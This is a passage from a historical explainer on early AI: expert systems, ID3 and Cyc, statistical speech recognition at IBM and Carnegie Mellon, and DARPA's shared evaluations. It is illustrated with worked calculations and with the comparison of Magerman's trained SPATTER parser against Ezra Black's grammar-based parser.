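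Rules also interact. In MYCIN, a high fever and a high white cell count both indicate a severe infection. If two rules use these signs and each gives a certainty factor of 0.6, the program combines them into 0.84, even if both signs largely reflect the same thing. Ten rules with a factor of 0.4 each would raise the certainty of a conclusion above 0.99. Anyone adding a rule therefore had to check whether it overlapped with existing ones. A system with 500 rules has about 125,000 pairs to consider, and one with 6,200 has about 19 million. Most pairs are unrelated, but somebody has to know which ones aren't. The MYCIN team put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended replacing certainty factors with networks based on probability theory.

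Exceptions require still more rules. MYCIN could needlessly ask whether a male patient was pregnant until the team added a rule that men are not pregnant. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, told the program that a sample from a male patient was amniotic fluid, and it accepted this. Doctors would not think to write a rule against this mistake because they would not make it themselves.

People who wrote rules for speech recognition and grammar had similar difficulties. High expectations made these difficulties worse in business. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) compared these expectations with the results of projects and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable problems. The market collapsed soon afterwards. According to Communications of the ACM, companies nevertheless went on automating their procedures with rules in the 1990s, calling this "business logic".

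### Finding the rules from examples

If experts can judge cases more easily than they can state rules, a program could learn the rules from their judgements. Donald Michie of the University of Edinburgh championed this idea. In the late 1970s he set a test problem using chess positions with king and rook against king and knight. The task was to tell from a position's features whether the side with the knight would lose within a fixed number of moves. The Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan responded with ID3, a program that builds a decision tree from labelled examples.

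ID3 chooses the questions in the tree one at a time, according to how much each reduces uncertainty about the label. If a share p of a group of messages is spam, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 for an even mixture and 0 if all the messages are of one kind. The ten messages used earlier to illustrate a spam filter, five of them spam, have H = 1. Asking whether a message has at least two exclamation marks separates them into four good messages, with H = 0, and a group of five spam messages and one good one, with H = 0.65. The average, weighted by the size of the groups, is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39. The question's information gain is the reduction from 1 to 0.39, or 0.61 bits. Asking about at least four exclamation marks would gain only 0.40 bits, so ID3 would prefer the first question. It would then look for another question to divide the mixed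 group.

This is supervised learning, but people can read the result as rules, such as "a message with fewer than two exclamation marks is good". By 1986 Quinlan had reported correct decision trees for training sets of up to 30,000 examples.

The method removed only part of the manual work, because people still had to invent the features. For the chess problem, this took Quinlan much longer than running the program. ID3 also went directly from features to a classification, while MYCIN reached its advice through chains of rules. The MYCIN team lacked the resources to try learning rules from cases. They also thought this would be difficult because it is hard to tell which rule is at fault when a chain of rules gives a wrong answer.

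### Cyc

Douglas Lenat believed that expert systems made absurd mistakes because they lacked the common sense that people take for granted, and that the solution was to enter more knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down this everyday knowledge in a logical language. To keep the entries from contradicting each other, his team divided them into contexts. For example, the entry that vampires do not exist can be in one context while the entry that Dracula is a vampire is in another, about fiction.

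Lenat estimated in 1986 that Cyc would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 it contained about 24.5 million rules and facts and had taken more than 1,000 person-years. He also expected Cyc to eventually know enough to learn mainly by reading, but people continued to enter its core knowledge by hand.

Lenat died in 2023. His company, Cycorp, still sells applications of Cyc, but Cyc has not become the shared foundation for AI programs that he intended. Today's widely used AI systems get most of their everyday knowledge from training on text. In one of his last papers, written with the psychologist Gary Marcus, Lenat proposed combining these systems with Cyc, whose conclusions people can check step by step.

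## 1972 to 1990: speech recognition as maximum likelihood estimation

In the 1970s some researchers built speech recognisers from knowledge entered by hand, while others estimated their recognisers' parameters from recordings and text. In 1971 the US defence research agency, ARPA (now DARPA), began planning a five-year project on speech understanding. The goal was a system that accepted connected speech from many speakers, had a 1,000-word vocabulary and misunderstood fewer than 10% of sentences. IBM started a speech group early in 1972, and only four of its members knew anything about speech.

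### Hearsay-II, Dragon and Harpy

A recogniser has to choose between many readings of the same sound. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) gives the example of a listener who is unsure whether a speaker said "till" or "tell", and then "rings" or "brings". That makes four possible phrases, and each further doubt multiplies the number.

Hearsay-II, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, dealt with this in much the same way as an expert system. It consisted of separate programs called knowledge sources, each with one kind of knowledge, such as how syllables form words or which words can follow each other. Like a rule in MYCIN, each program had a condition and an action. The programs posted their guesses about sounds, words and phrases in a shared database called the blackboard, along with a rating of each guess's credibility. Guesses that fitted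 together raised each other's ratings. Hearsay-II interpreted 90% of its test sentences correctly.

James Baker, a graduate student at the same university, based his system, Dragon, on a single mathematical model, a network that combined grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation and gave each step a probability. Each path represented one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence, and the program searched all the paths for the best match to the sound. *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, an account from about 1977 by Reddy, the head of the Carnegie Mellon group, reports that Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong over a range of tasks. It made fewer errors than Hearsay-I, the predecessor of Hearsay-II, which got 69% wrong, but it was five to ten times slower.

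Bruce Lowerre then compared these two systems to find out which design choices mattered. His 1976 thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, describes the system he built as a result. Harpy kept Dragon's network but dropped the probabilities of the steps. It compared the sound with stored templates and used beam search, which follows only the paths that score close to the best one. On a document retrieval task with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, Harpy got 3% of words wrong and misunderstood 5% of sentences, which met ARPA's goals.

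Harpy, the project's most successful system, therefore made less use of probability than Dragon. But its task was narrow. It could recognise only sentences that its grammar allowed, which ruled out most mistakes in advance. The grammar also made a large difference to Hearsay-II, which in one test misunderstood 16% of sentences with Harpy's grammar and 26% with a more complex one.

### IBM's formula

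Fred Jelinek recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, a 2009 talk, that IBM feared its customers would one day have all the computing power they needed. Speech recognition looked likely to use much more of it, which gave the company a commercial reason to study speech. Jelinek, an information theorist at Cornell University, joined IBM's speech group for a summer job in 1972 and was running it by the end of the summer.

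He and his colleagues treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel, the basic problem of information theory. The speaker chooses a string of words, W, and the channel turns it into a sound, A. The recogniser has to find the most probable W given A. By Bayes' rule,

P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

Since P(A) is the same for every candidate, the recogniser can ignore it and choose the W with the largest value of

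P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the acoustic model, which gives the probability that somebody saying W would produce this sound. The second is the language model, which gives the probability of W before anyone has heard the sound. Suppose the sound fits "till Bob" a little better than "tell Bob", so that P(A | W) is 0.003 for "till Bob" and 0.002 for "tell Bob". If people say "tell Bob" ten times as often, the product of the two factors is nearly seven times as large for "tell Bob", and the recogniser chooses it.

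When all errors count the same, this is the rule Chow proposed for reading machines in 1957. IBM's contribution was to estimate both factors for whole sentences from data. The acoustic model needs recordings with transcripts, but the language model needs only text, which is much easier to collect. Rabiner and Juang (2004), in *Statistical Methods for the Recognition and Understanding of Speech*, contrast this approach with earlier attempts to apply phonetic and linguistic knowledge directly, which they say had "remarkably little success".

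### Training a hidden Markov model

IBM's system converted each hundredth of a second of sound into one of 200 symbols, so a second of speech became a string of 100 symbols. The group calculated the probability of such a string using a hidden Markov model, which has a set of states. At each step, the model emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend on its current state. It then stays in that state or moves to another, again with fixed probabilities. The model is called hidden because an observer would see the symbols but not the states.

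The model of a speech sound might have three states, for the sound's beginning, middle and end. If someone speaks slowly, the model stays in each state longer. Engineers use a pronouncing dictionary to join the models of about 50 sounds into words, and then join the words into sentences. The system can then recognise a word that was not in its training recordings. IBM later gave a sound different models depending on its neighbours. With 50 sounds there are 125,000 combinations of a sound and its two neighbours, so IBM used decision trees to group similar combinations.

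In *Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models*, Paul explains that nobody knew how to choose the form of such a model automatically, but that efficient methods could estimate its parameters once someone had chosen the form. The usual principle was maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If the states were visible, this would only require counting, as in Graham's spam filter. Because they are hidden, the Baum-Welch procedure uses the current parameters to calculate the probability of each sequence of states, then counts each sequence in proportion to its probability.

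A simple model has two states, 1 and 2, and two symbols, a and b. It starts in state 1, where it emits a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. After each symbol in state 1, it stays there or moves to state 2, with probability 0.5 each. In state 2 it emits a with probability 0.2 and b with probability 0.8, and it never leaves. The training string is a, b, b, and the last symbol must come from state 2, so only two sequences of states are possible.

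| States | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.048 | 20% |
| 1, 2, 2 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.192 | 80% |

The total probability of the string is 0.24. State 1 certainly emitted the a, and it emitted a b only in the first sequence, which counts as 0.2 of a b. The new probability that state 1 emits a is therefore 1/1.2, or 0.83. The model stayed in state 1 0.2 times and left it once, so the new probability of staying is 0.2/1.2, or 0.17. State 2 emitted only b, so the new probability that it emits b is 1. These values raise the probability of the string from 0.24 to 0.71.

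Further rounds raise the probability more, and no round lowers it, but the procedure can settle on values that are not the best possible. Real recordings have too many state sequences to list, so the procedure adds up their probabilities moment by moment, once forwards and once backwards through the string.

With this method, people needed to write down only what a speaker had said, not where each sound began and ended. But in the example, state 2 can no longer emit an a after one round, so the model would treat any recording with an a in that place as impossible. Three symbols are too little evidence for that. Bahl, Jelinek and Mercer (1983), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to Continuous Speech Recognition*, paid special attention to estimating parameters from sparse data.

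### Perplexity, and who had the harder test

Jelinek's group at IBM also began with an artificial language. Its New Raleigh grammar produced sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol", which speakers read aloud in a soundproof room. The ARPA teams measured the difficulty of their languages by the branching factor, the average number of words that could come next. Jelinek's group thought this measure was wrong and invented another, called perplexity.

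If a word has probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p bits. Perplexity is two to the power of the average surprise per word. For example, if three words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprises are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, predicting these words is as hard as choosing among four equally likely ones. Perplexity can measure how difficult a task is or how well a language model predicts a text, and AI developers still use it in 2026.

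The branching factor can make a language look harder than it is. If a grammar allows 100 equally likely words at one point and only one at the next, the average number of choices is 50.5. The average surprise is half of log₂ 100, which gives a perplexity of 10. In 1977 Jelinek and his colleagues published a comparison of three tasks:

| Task | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Perplexity per word |
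|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Raleigh grammar | 250 | 7.32 | 7.74 |
| Carnegie Mellon, ARPA project | 1,011 | 35 | 6.41 |
| IBM, text about lasers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21.11 |

Carnegie Mellon's task had four times as many words as IBM's Raleigh task and was almost five times as hard when measured by branching factor, but it was slightly easier when measured by perplexity.

In his 2009 talk, Jelinek remembered a much bigger difference, with a perplexity of about 7 for New Raleigh and 2 for the ARPA task. The 1977 comparison does not support the figure of 2. Jelinek may have confused that measure with perplexity per speech sound, which the comparison also gives, at 1.69 for Raleigh and 1.52 for the Carnegie Mellon task.

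He also seems to have misremembered the task. He calls it Resource Management and gives examples about warships, such as a question about how many ships were in Galveston. According to Reddy's account from the time, Carnegie Mellon's task was document retrieval. Wolf describes another system in the project, HWIM, whose task was managing travel budgets. Resource Management was a DARPA test of the late 1980s, and *Performance vs. Perplexity*, a later comparison of speech tasks, lists it with a perplexity of 60.

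Jelinek considered Dragon clearly the best system in the project. Reddy, who had worked on Harpy, ranked Harpy and Hearsay-II first. The project's steering committee also singled out Harpy in its summary report, *Speech understanding systems* (1977), which reports that it achieved 91% sentence accuracy for five speakers. Jelinek's view makes more sense as a judgement about influence, since Harpy's network came from Dragon and later recognisers used probabilities again, as Dragon had. Baker and his wife Janet, who had worked on Dragon with him, also joined Jelinek's group at IBM.

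### Tangora and the trigram

Around 1978 IBM's group gave up artificial grammars and began to work on sentences from the company's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. To make the task easier, they had speakers pause between words and trained a separate acoustic model for each speaker. They called the system Tangora, after Albert Tangora, who typed 147 words a minute for an hour in 1923. By 1984 it ran in close to real time, as they had promised IBM's management.

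With an artificial grammar, the group knew the probability of every sentence. For real correspondence they had to estimate it, and they expected to need English grammar for this. A linguist in the group, Stan Petrick, had told them: "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar." He never did. John Cocke, a computer designer at IBM, suggested predicting each word from the two before it. This is a trigram model:

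P(w₁ … wₖ) ≈ P(w₁, w₂) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₖ | wₖ₋₂, wₖ₋₁)

The obvious way to estimate these probabilities is to count. If "thank you" occurs 200 times in a collection of letters and "for" follows it 120 times, the estimated probability of "for" is 0.6. But 5,000 words can form 125 billion three-word sequences, and most of them never occur in any collection. If a speaker used a sequence with a count of zero, P(W) would be zero and the recogniser would certainly make a mistake.

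The group therefore mixed three estimates, a method known as smoothing:

P(w | u, v) = λ₃ × f(w | u, v) + λ₂ × f(w | v) + λ₁ × f(w)

Here u and v are the two previous words. The first f is how often w follows the pair, the second is how often it follows v, and the third is how often it occurs at all. The weights λ are positive or zero and add up to 1. Suppose that "report" never follows "annual sales" in the collection, but follows "sales" 5% of the time and makes up 0.2% of all words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its probability is 0 + 0.015 + 0.0002 = 0.0152, instead of the 0 that the first f alone would give.

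These weights also come from data, but it has to be different text from that used for counting. On the original text, the three-word frequencies always fit best, so they would get all the weight. A version of the Baum-Welch procedure can set the weights using fresh text. For each word, a program calculates what share of the probability came from each of the three terms. In the example, almost 99% came from the two-word frequency. The average shares over the whole text become the new weights, and the program repeats this until the weights stop changing.

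Chen and Goodman (1999) still included the method among the techniques they compared in *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling*. More training text also left fewer word sequences unseen, and by 1990 IBM had trained a language model on 200 million words.

### The remark about linguists

A trigram model contains no grammatical categories such as subject or verb, and many people thought it could not work. In 1969 the linguist Noam Chomsky stated that "the notion 'probability of a sentence' is an entirely useless one", as quoted in Ney (2012), *The Statistical Approach to Speech Recognition and Natural Language Processing*. Ney adds that most experts on language processing and AI agreed. One of them was Bob Moore, who recalls in Chelba (2010), *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, that he heard Jelinek speak in 1984 and was sure the approach could not be useful. He changed his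 mind over the following years and ended up working on statistical methods.

Jelinek became famous for saying at a 1988 workshop, "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves." According to his own history of the group, however, IBM had lent it three linguists, who later went back to their own department. As a student, Jelinek had attended Chomsky's lectures and wanted to switch to linguistics, but his adviser made him finish his doctorate first. In 2004 he gave a prize lecture titled "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists", partly to correct the impression that he disliked them. He remained convinced for years that grammar would improve on trigrams, and in 1987 his group ordered a large collection of hand-parsed sentences to train a parser.

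The remark also lumped different opponents together. Wilks (1993), an AI researcher, resented IBM's habit of calling everyone it disagreed with a linguist. He pointed out that many people in AI had rejected Chomsky's style of linguistics because its practitioners did not care whether a system performed well. The builders of Hearsay-II, for instance, had cared about performance and tested it.

Better evidence comes from what IBM's rivals did next. During the 1980s Carnegie Mellon tried both a system based on engineered knowledge and a statistical one, Sphinx, which it demonstrated in 1987. Reddy, in *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, calls Sphinx the first system to recognise continuous speech accurately with a large vocabulary and any speaker. BBN, the company that had built HWIM, also moved to hidden Markov models. Its new system, BYBLOS, achieved the highest accuracy up to then on the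 government's standard 1,000-word test. Baker, Deng and colleagues (2009), in *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1*, call the introduction of statistical methods the field's most significant shift. Hidden Markov models were still dominant when they wrote, but neural networks have since replaced them in leading systems.

These systems still used linguistic knowledge. People chose the set of speech sounds and wrote the pronouncing dictionaries, and BYBLOS also used knowledge of phonetics and grammar. Training replaced experts in deciding how much weight to give each piece of evidence, which they had found the hardest part to do by hand.

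### When the likeliest model makes more errors

Like the logistic loss in the spam filter, the likelihood is a surrogate for the number of errors, and the parameters that maximise it may not give the fewest errors. Suppose someone says "tell", the only other candidate is "till", and both words are equally common. The table compares two settings of the acoustic parameters.

| Setting | P(A given "tell") | P(A given "till") | Recogniser's choice | P("tell" given A) |
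|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.004 | 0.006 | till | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.003 | 0.001 | tell | 0.75 |

Maximum likelihood favours the first setting because it makes the recording of "tell" more probable. But with this setting the recogniser chooses the wrong word. The two words share the models for their first and last sounds, so a change that makes the recording more probable under one word can make it even more probable under the other.

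This problem would disappear with unlimited data and a correct model of speech, because training would find the true probabilities and choosing the most probable sentence would then give the fewest wrong sentences. But a hidden Markov model is only a rough description of speech. It assumes, for instance, that each symbol depends only on the current state, although neighbouring moments of speech are closely related.

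In 1986 Robert Mercer and his colleagues at IBM proposed a different objective function. For each recording A with the correct words W, training should maximise

log [ P(A | W) × P(W) / sum over all word strings V of P(A | V) × P(V) ]

The fraction is P(W | A), the probability of the correct words given the sound. Maximum mutual information training raises this probability by making the correct words fit the sound better than their rivals do, so it favours the second setting in the table. With only two candidates, the negative of this logarithm is the logistic loss that the spam filter at the beginning used.

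The new objective was harder to optimise. The sum covers every possible string of words, so engineers had to approximate it with the most plausible competing strings. They could also no longer use the simple counting of the Baum-Welch procedure. Ney argues that maximum likelihood nevertheless solves a harder problem than necessary, since it models the sounds themselves when the task is only to tell words apart. He notes that pattern recognition had long had methods for telling classes apart, which speech researchers had forgotten. The perceptron, for example, changed its weights only when it made a mistake.

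Maximum mutual information is still a surrogate for the error rate. A method from the 2000s approximated the error rate more closely by giving credit for each word or speech sound that a candidate sentence got right. Ney reports a comparison of the three objectives on handwritten English. Engineers can apply the same kind of model to handwriting by treating a line of writing like a stretch of sound. Maximum likelihood training got 39.4% of words wrong, maximum mutual information 31.6% and the newer method 30.0%.

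## 1986 to 1995: shared test sets, and a grammarian against a trained parser

In the late 1980s the US government began to judge speech and language research by scores on shared tests. It wanted to stop paying for empty promises, but the tests also let researchers compare hand-programmed systems with trained ones on the same data. One of the most direct comparisons was in parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence.

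### Pierce's letter

In 1969 John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. He wrote that the researchers behaved "not like scientists, but like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" (quoted in *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang's 2024 history of competition in AI research). Pierce had earlier chaired the committee behind the ALPAC report, which was just as critical of machine translation.

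Pierce argued that people understand speech largely by guessing. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), named after Pierce's letter, repeats his example of a noisy train, where a native speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language to recognise speech in general. IBM's trigram model later did part of this guessing using only counts of three-word sequences.

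He also complained that the experiments had established nothing clear or certain. That complaint was harder to answer, because a laboratory that chose its own speakers, vocabulary and measure of success could report almost any figure. Munson had said much the same about character readers a year earlier.

Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research for several years. ARPA still began its five-year speech project in 1971, but did not extend it. Other parts of AI had also disappointed their funders. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that in 1966 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. After many such promises, officials at DARPA, as ARPA was now called, struggled to tell whether the field was progressing.

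### DARPA's common tasks

Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s by making evaluation the centre of the programme. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) thinks no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

Wayne's method became known as the common task framework. The organisers define a task, give every team the same training examples with the correct answers, and keep the test examples hidden until the evaluation. Each team then runs its system on the test inputs, and a neutral body scores the outputs with a measure everyone agreed on in advance. For DARPA, this body was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

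One of the programme's first products was TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on such collections, describes its 6,300 recordings, ten sentences read by each of 630 speakers. TIMIT came on a CD-ROM, divided into a training set and a test set. Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments and 70% were men, so a good score was mainly evidence that a system could recognise the speech of people like them.

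At first few people liked the framework. Orr and Kang quote one objection, "You can not turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure", and a researcher who said he felt he was back in first grade. But researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour, and some laboratories took part without any money from DARPA. According to the abstract of a 2011 talk at the AAAS, the American science association, the evaluations were an attempt to prevent fraud and turned out to be very good at spreading ideas between teams.

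### Irises and newspaper sentences

Researchers outside DARPA's programme also began to share data. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. The UCI repository became popular because it was easy to use and let people compare their results with earlier ones on the same task. Its best-known dataset gives measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species. Unlike DARPA's tests, the repository had no hidden answers, so users had to set aside test examples themselves.

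Parsing needed a different kind of data. In the command "Print the file in the buffer", the last three words specify which file to print, while in "Print the file on the printer" they specify where to print it. A parser has to choose whether such a phrase describes the file or the printing, and a long sentence requires many choices like this. A treebank is a collection of sentences in which people have marked the correct structure, usually as a tree of phrases within phrases.

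David Magerman wanted to train a parser on such data for his undergraduate thesis in 1990, but no treebank was publicly available. The University of Pennsylvania soon released the Penn Treebank, which included articles from the Wall Street Journal. To produce it quickly, the university had programs analyse each sentence first and people correct the results. In his doctoral thesis, *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* (1994), Magerman complains that early versions contained unmatched brackets and sentences that nobody had corrected.

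### Ezra Black's grammar

For his doctorate, Magerman worked with IBM's speech group, which had its own treebank of sentences from computer manuals. Annotators at the University of Lancaster had analysed the sentences from scratch. IBM also had a parser built on a grammar by Ezra Black, a linguist who had spent most of a decade improving it. The grammar had 672 rule templates, which expanded into several hundred thousand specific rules.

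Black's parser was only partly hand-programmed. His rules determined which structures were possible, and the parser ranked them using probabilities estimated from data. The experiment therefore tested whether a parser still needed a grammar written by an expert.

Black had been trying to raise the share of sentences without crossing brackets. Two brackets cross if they overlap but neither contains the other. Suppose the treebank groups a command as "print [the file] [on the printer]". A parser that groups "the file on" as a phrase has a crossing bracket, because this phrase includes only part of "on the printer". A sentence with even one crossing bracket counts as a failure.

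This measure misses many mistakes. If the parser treats "the file on the printer" as a single phrase, its analysis of the command is wrong, but no brackets cross. A parser that marks no phrases gets a perfect score. Magerman called it misguided to use this measure alone, but he had no results for Black's parser on any other.

### How the trained parser chose its questions

Magerman's parser, SPATTER, had no grammar. It built each parse tree from the words up by making small decisions, such as whether a word was a noun or a verb, whether it began or ended a phrase, and what kind of phrase it was. A decision tree estimated the probability of each option.

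As in Quinlan's ID3, training repeatedly chose the question that most reduced uncertainty about the right answer. The questions were about nearby words, parts of speech and phrases. In Magerman's illustration, a tree labels the word "bear". If the previous word is an article such as "the", the tree gives "noun" a probability of 0.8 and "verb" 0.2. The program could use up to 30 yes-or-no questions about a word, each dividing the vocabulary into two groups. Another program had formed these groups from statistics on which words appear next to each other.

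Only two or three training examples might reach the end of a long series of questions, so Magerman smoothed the probabilities there as IBM had in its trigram model, mixing them with those from earlier points in the tree. He set the weights for this mixture using 2,800 separate sentences.

SPATTER scored each complete analysis by multiplying the probabilities of all the decisions used to build it, then chose the analysis with the highest score. That analysis could be wrong. For a manual's instruction to press "the carriage restore key", SPATTER gave the correct analysis a probability of 0.023 but chose another, with a probability of 0.029, in which "restore" was a verb.

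People still supplied some linguistic knowledge by choosing the categories and writing a table for finding the main word of each phrase. Jelinek, Lafferty and colleagues reported in *Decision Tree Parsing using a Hidden Derivation Model* that the rules in this table took "the better part of an hour" to write.

### 78% against 69%

Magerman trained SPATTER on the material that Black had used to develop his grammar. He then tested it on the same 1,473 sentences that IBM had used to test Black's parser, which were 3 to 30 words long and averaged 13.7. The preface of Magerman's thesis reports that 78% of SPATTER's analyses had no crossing brackets, against 69% for Black's parser.

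The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The results chapter of the thesis gives the 78% for sentences of at most 25 words, while Jelinek and colleagues give it for a test of 1,100 sentences. Magerman's later paper, *Statistical Decision-Tree Models for Parsing*, reports 76% for the full set of 1,473, again compared with 69%.

Even the smaller gap is too large to be due to chance. SPATTER succeeded on 76% of the sentences, or about 1,119, and Black's parser on 69%, or about 1,016, a difference of 103. A sign test uses only the sentences where one parser succeeded and the other failed. If the parsers are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that succeeded on any of these sentences.

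Magerman did not publish these counts for the two parsers, but SPATTER failed on about 354 sentences and Black's parser on about 457. If they never failed on the same sentence, there were 811 sentences on which only one of them failed, the largest number possible. In 811 coin tosses, the standard deviation of the difference between heads and tails is √811, or about 28.5. The difference between the parsers, 103, is 3.6 times as large, and chance would produce one that big about once in 3,000 comparisons. If the parsers failed on some of the same sentences, chance is an even less likely explanation.

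It is less certain that SPATTER's analyses were more useful. SPATTER had learned to reproduce the annotators' brackets, while Black's grammar gave more elaborate analyses. Magerman acknowledged that nobody had yet shown the simpler trees to be as useful in a complete language system. Only 38% of SPATTER's analyses matched the treebank exactly, including every label.

Magerman had hoped to show that a parser could do without linguists, but concluded that he had not. He thought people are good at identifying what matters in a decision but bad at working out how much weight to give it, so linguists should suggest the questions used in the program's decisions, and training should determine the weights. He also wrote that Black, who had never believed in his approach, had been right on many of the points they disagreed about.

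### The Wall Street Journal

For his later paper, Magerman trained SPATTER on about 40,000 Wall Street Journal sentences from the Penn Treebank. He reported precision, the share of the parser's phrases that are also in the treebank, and recall, the share of the treebank's phrases that the parser finds.

| Test sentences | Number | Precision | Recall | Sentences without crossing brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
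| Up to 40 words | 1,759 | 86.3% | 85.8% | 55.4% |
| 10 to 20 words | 653 | 90.8% | 90.3% | 73.8% |

Requiring the right label for each phrase lowered precision and recall by about two points. Magerman considered these results far better than any published before. His results show that the method worked on harder text, but not by how much it would have beaten a grammarian, because he did not test a hand-written grammar on the same sentences.

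### Why scores favoured trained systems

Jelinek and colleagues describe how a grammarian studies sentences, writes rules, looks at the parser's errors and revises the rules, usually for several years. A revision that fixes one sentence can break another that the parser used to handle correctly. If a revision takes a day to write and check, the grammarian can try about 250 a year.

At every branching point, SPATTER's training program compared hundreds of questions by calculating how well each one separated all the training examples that reached it. Growing a full set of trees took almost two days on one machine. An agreed score helps a grammarian see whether a revision was an improvement, but a training program can use a score, or a surrogate for it, to make the revisions itself.

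As with the spam filter and IBM's speech models, improving the surrogate did not always improve the score. SPATTER's training reduced uncertainty, but Magerman pointed out that uncertainty can fall while errors rise.

Scores could also favour hand-programmed systems. For tasks such as extracting particular facts from articles, SRI replaced a parser based on a full grammar with FASTUS, which looked for hand-written patterns and ignored the rest of the text. People could write good patterns for one narrow subject but had to start almost from scratch for the next, whereas a trained system needed new annotated examples.

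### How many test cases a comparison needs

A lead of seven points is easy to detect with 1,473 sentences, but most improvements are much smaller. Suppose two systems take the same test of n cases, and on a share q of them one system is right and the other wrong. If the systems are equally good, the lead of one over the other has a standard deviation of about √(q/n). By a common rule, a lead d is convincing if it is at least twice this large, which requires

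n = 4q / d²

The number of cases needed therefore grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many cases. The table shows this for two systems that are each right about 75% of the time and fail independently (q = 0.375), and for two similar systems (q = 0.1).

| Lead to detect | Cases needed if failures are independent | Cases needed for similar systems |
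|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 940 | 250 |
| 2 points | 3,750 | 1,000 |
| 1 point | 15,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 points | 60,000 | 16,000 |

With these numbers, a true lead of the given size would pass the test only about half the time. Doubling the number of cases would raise this to about 80%.

In Magerman's own results, four versions of SPATTER matched the treebank exactly on between 36.6% and 37.7% of sentences. Two of them had different results on 155 sentences, with one version matching on 80 and the other on 75. With so few differences, a test set of 1,473 sentences is large enough to detect a lead of about 1.7 points, but the four versions were within 1.1 points of each other, too close to rank. On the 150 irises, two classifiers that differ on a tenth of the flowers must be about five points apart for the lead to be detectable.

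These calculations assume that nobody has adapted a system to the test. Magerman warned that someone who keeps changing rules until the score on one test set rises may have improved only that score. He also found that SPATTER scored significantly higher when its test sentences directly followed its training sentences in the collection, because neighbouring sentences resemble each other.

### What the contests left out

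Critics argue that competition narrows research to whatever the score measures. Magerman, who wanted stricter scoring, complained that a fact-extraction program could misread much of an article and still find the required facts, so researchers had stopped working on the finer points of understanding language. Church (2017), in another *Emerging trends* column, complains that publications report better numbers and less insight.

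Orr and Kang add that a single score leaves out the effort a system requires. Their example is the Netflix Prize of 2006 to 2009, in which the film rental company offered $1 million for predicting customers' ratings 10% more accurately. The winning entry combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix never used it because the gain did not justify the engineering work. By then the company was also moving to streaming, where it could see what people watched and had less need to predict their ratings.

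Researchers could also agree on a score while disagreeing about how to analyse a sentence. The crossing-brackets measure came from a 1990 workshop where researchers with different grammars wanted a common test. They left out the names of phrases and parts of speech because they would have struggled to agree on them. Treebank annotators disagreed too. When two Lancaster annotators analysed the same sentence, their trees were identical only slightly more than half the time, and for the Penn Treebank the figure was 23%. A parser's analysis that differs from the treebank's may therefore be a reasonable alternative rather than a mistake. Lancaster reduced this problem for its test sentences by having several people analyse each one and using the version they agreed on.

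Defenders reply that shared tests made results comparable, as Highleyman's punched cards had for a few laboratories in the 1960s. Before treebanks, a grammarian or a colleague often read a few hundred analyses and reported how many seemed right. Other researchers could not check this judgement. Even with a treebank, a comparison failed if someone changed the data. Magerman recounts that Rens Bod reported 96% exact matches on sentences from the Penn Treebank, although IBM researchers had calculated that inconsistencies in the treebank limited exact matches to 70% in a fair test. Bod later explained that he had corrected the data by hand, and Magerman's group had to abandon its planned comparison.

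The defenders have the better case when the choice is between programming and training. Black and Magerman disagreed about how to build a parser, and without common sentences and a common measure they could only have argued about it. The critics are right that the result covers only what the measure recorded, which here was where phrases begin and end. Later researchers studied in detail the separate question of whether a high score carries over to other data and uses.

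### From writing rules to annotating sentences

Magerman's method required years of annotation instead of years of writing rules. The Lancaster annotators analysed about 35,000 sentences from the manuals, and repeatedly revised their analyses with IBM's researchers until they were consistent enough for training. Jelinek and colleagues thought this was much less work than writing a grammar, and expected the annotated sentences to remain useful for longer.

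Annotation was also easier to share. One person had to understand how all of Black's rules fitted together, while dozens of annotators could each analyse different sentences by following a manual. As the builders of expert systems had found, people can judge a case more easily than they can state a general rule. But annotators still had to know grammar, and the people who wrote their manual had to decide what counted as a correct analysis.

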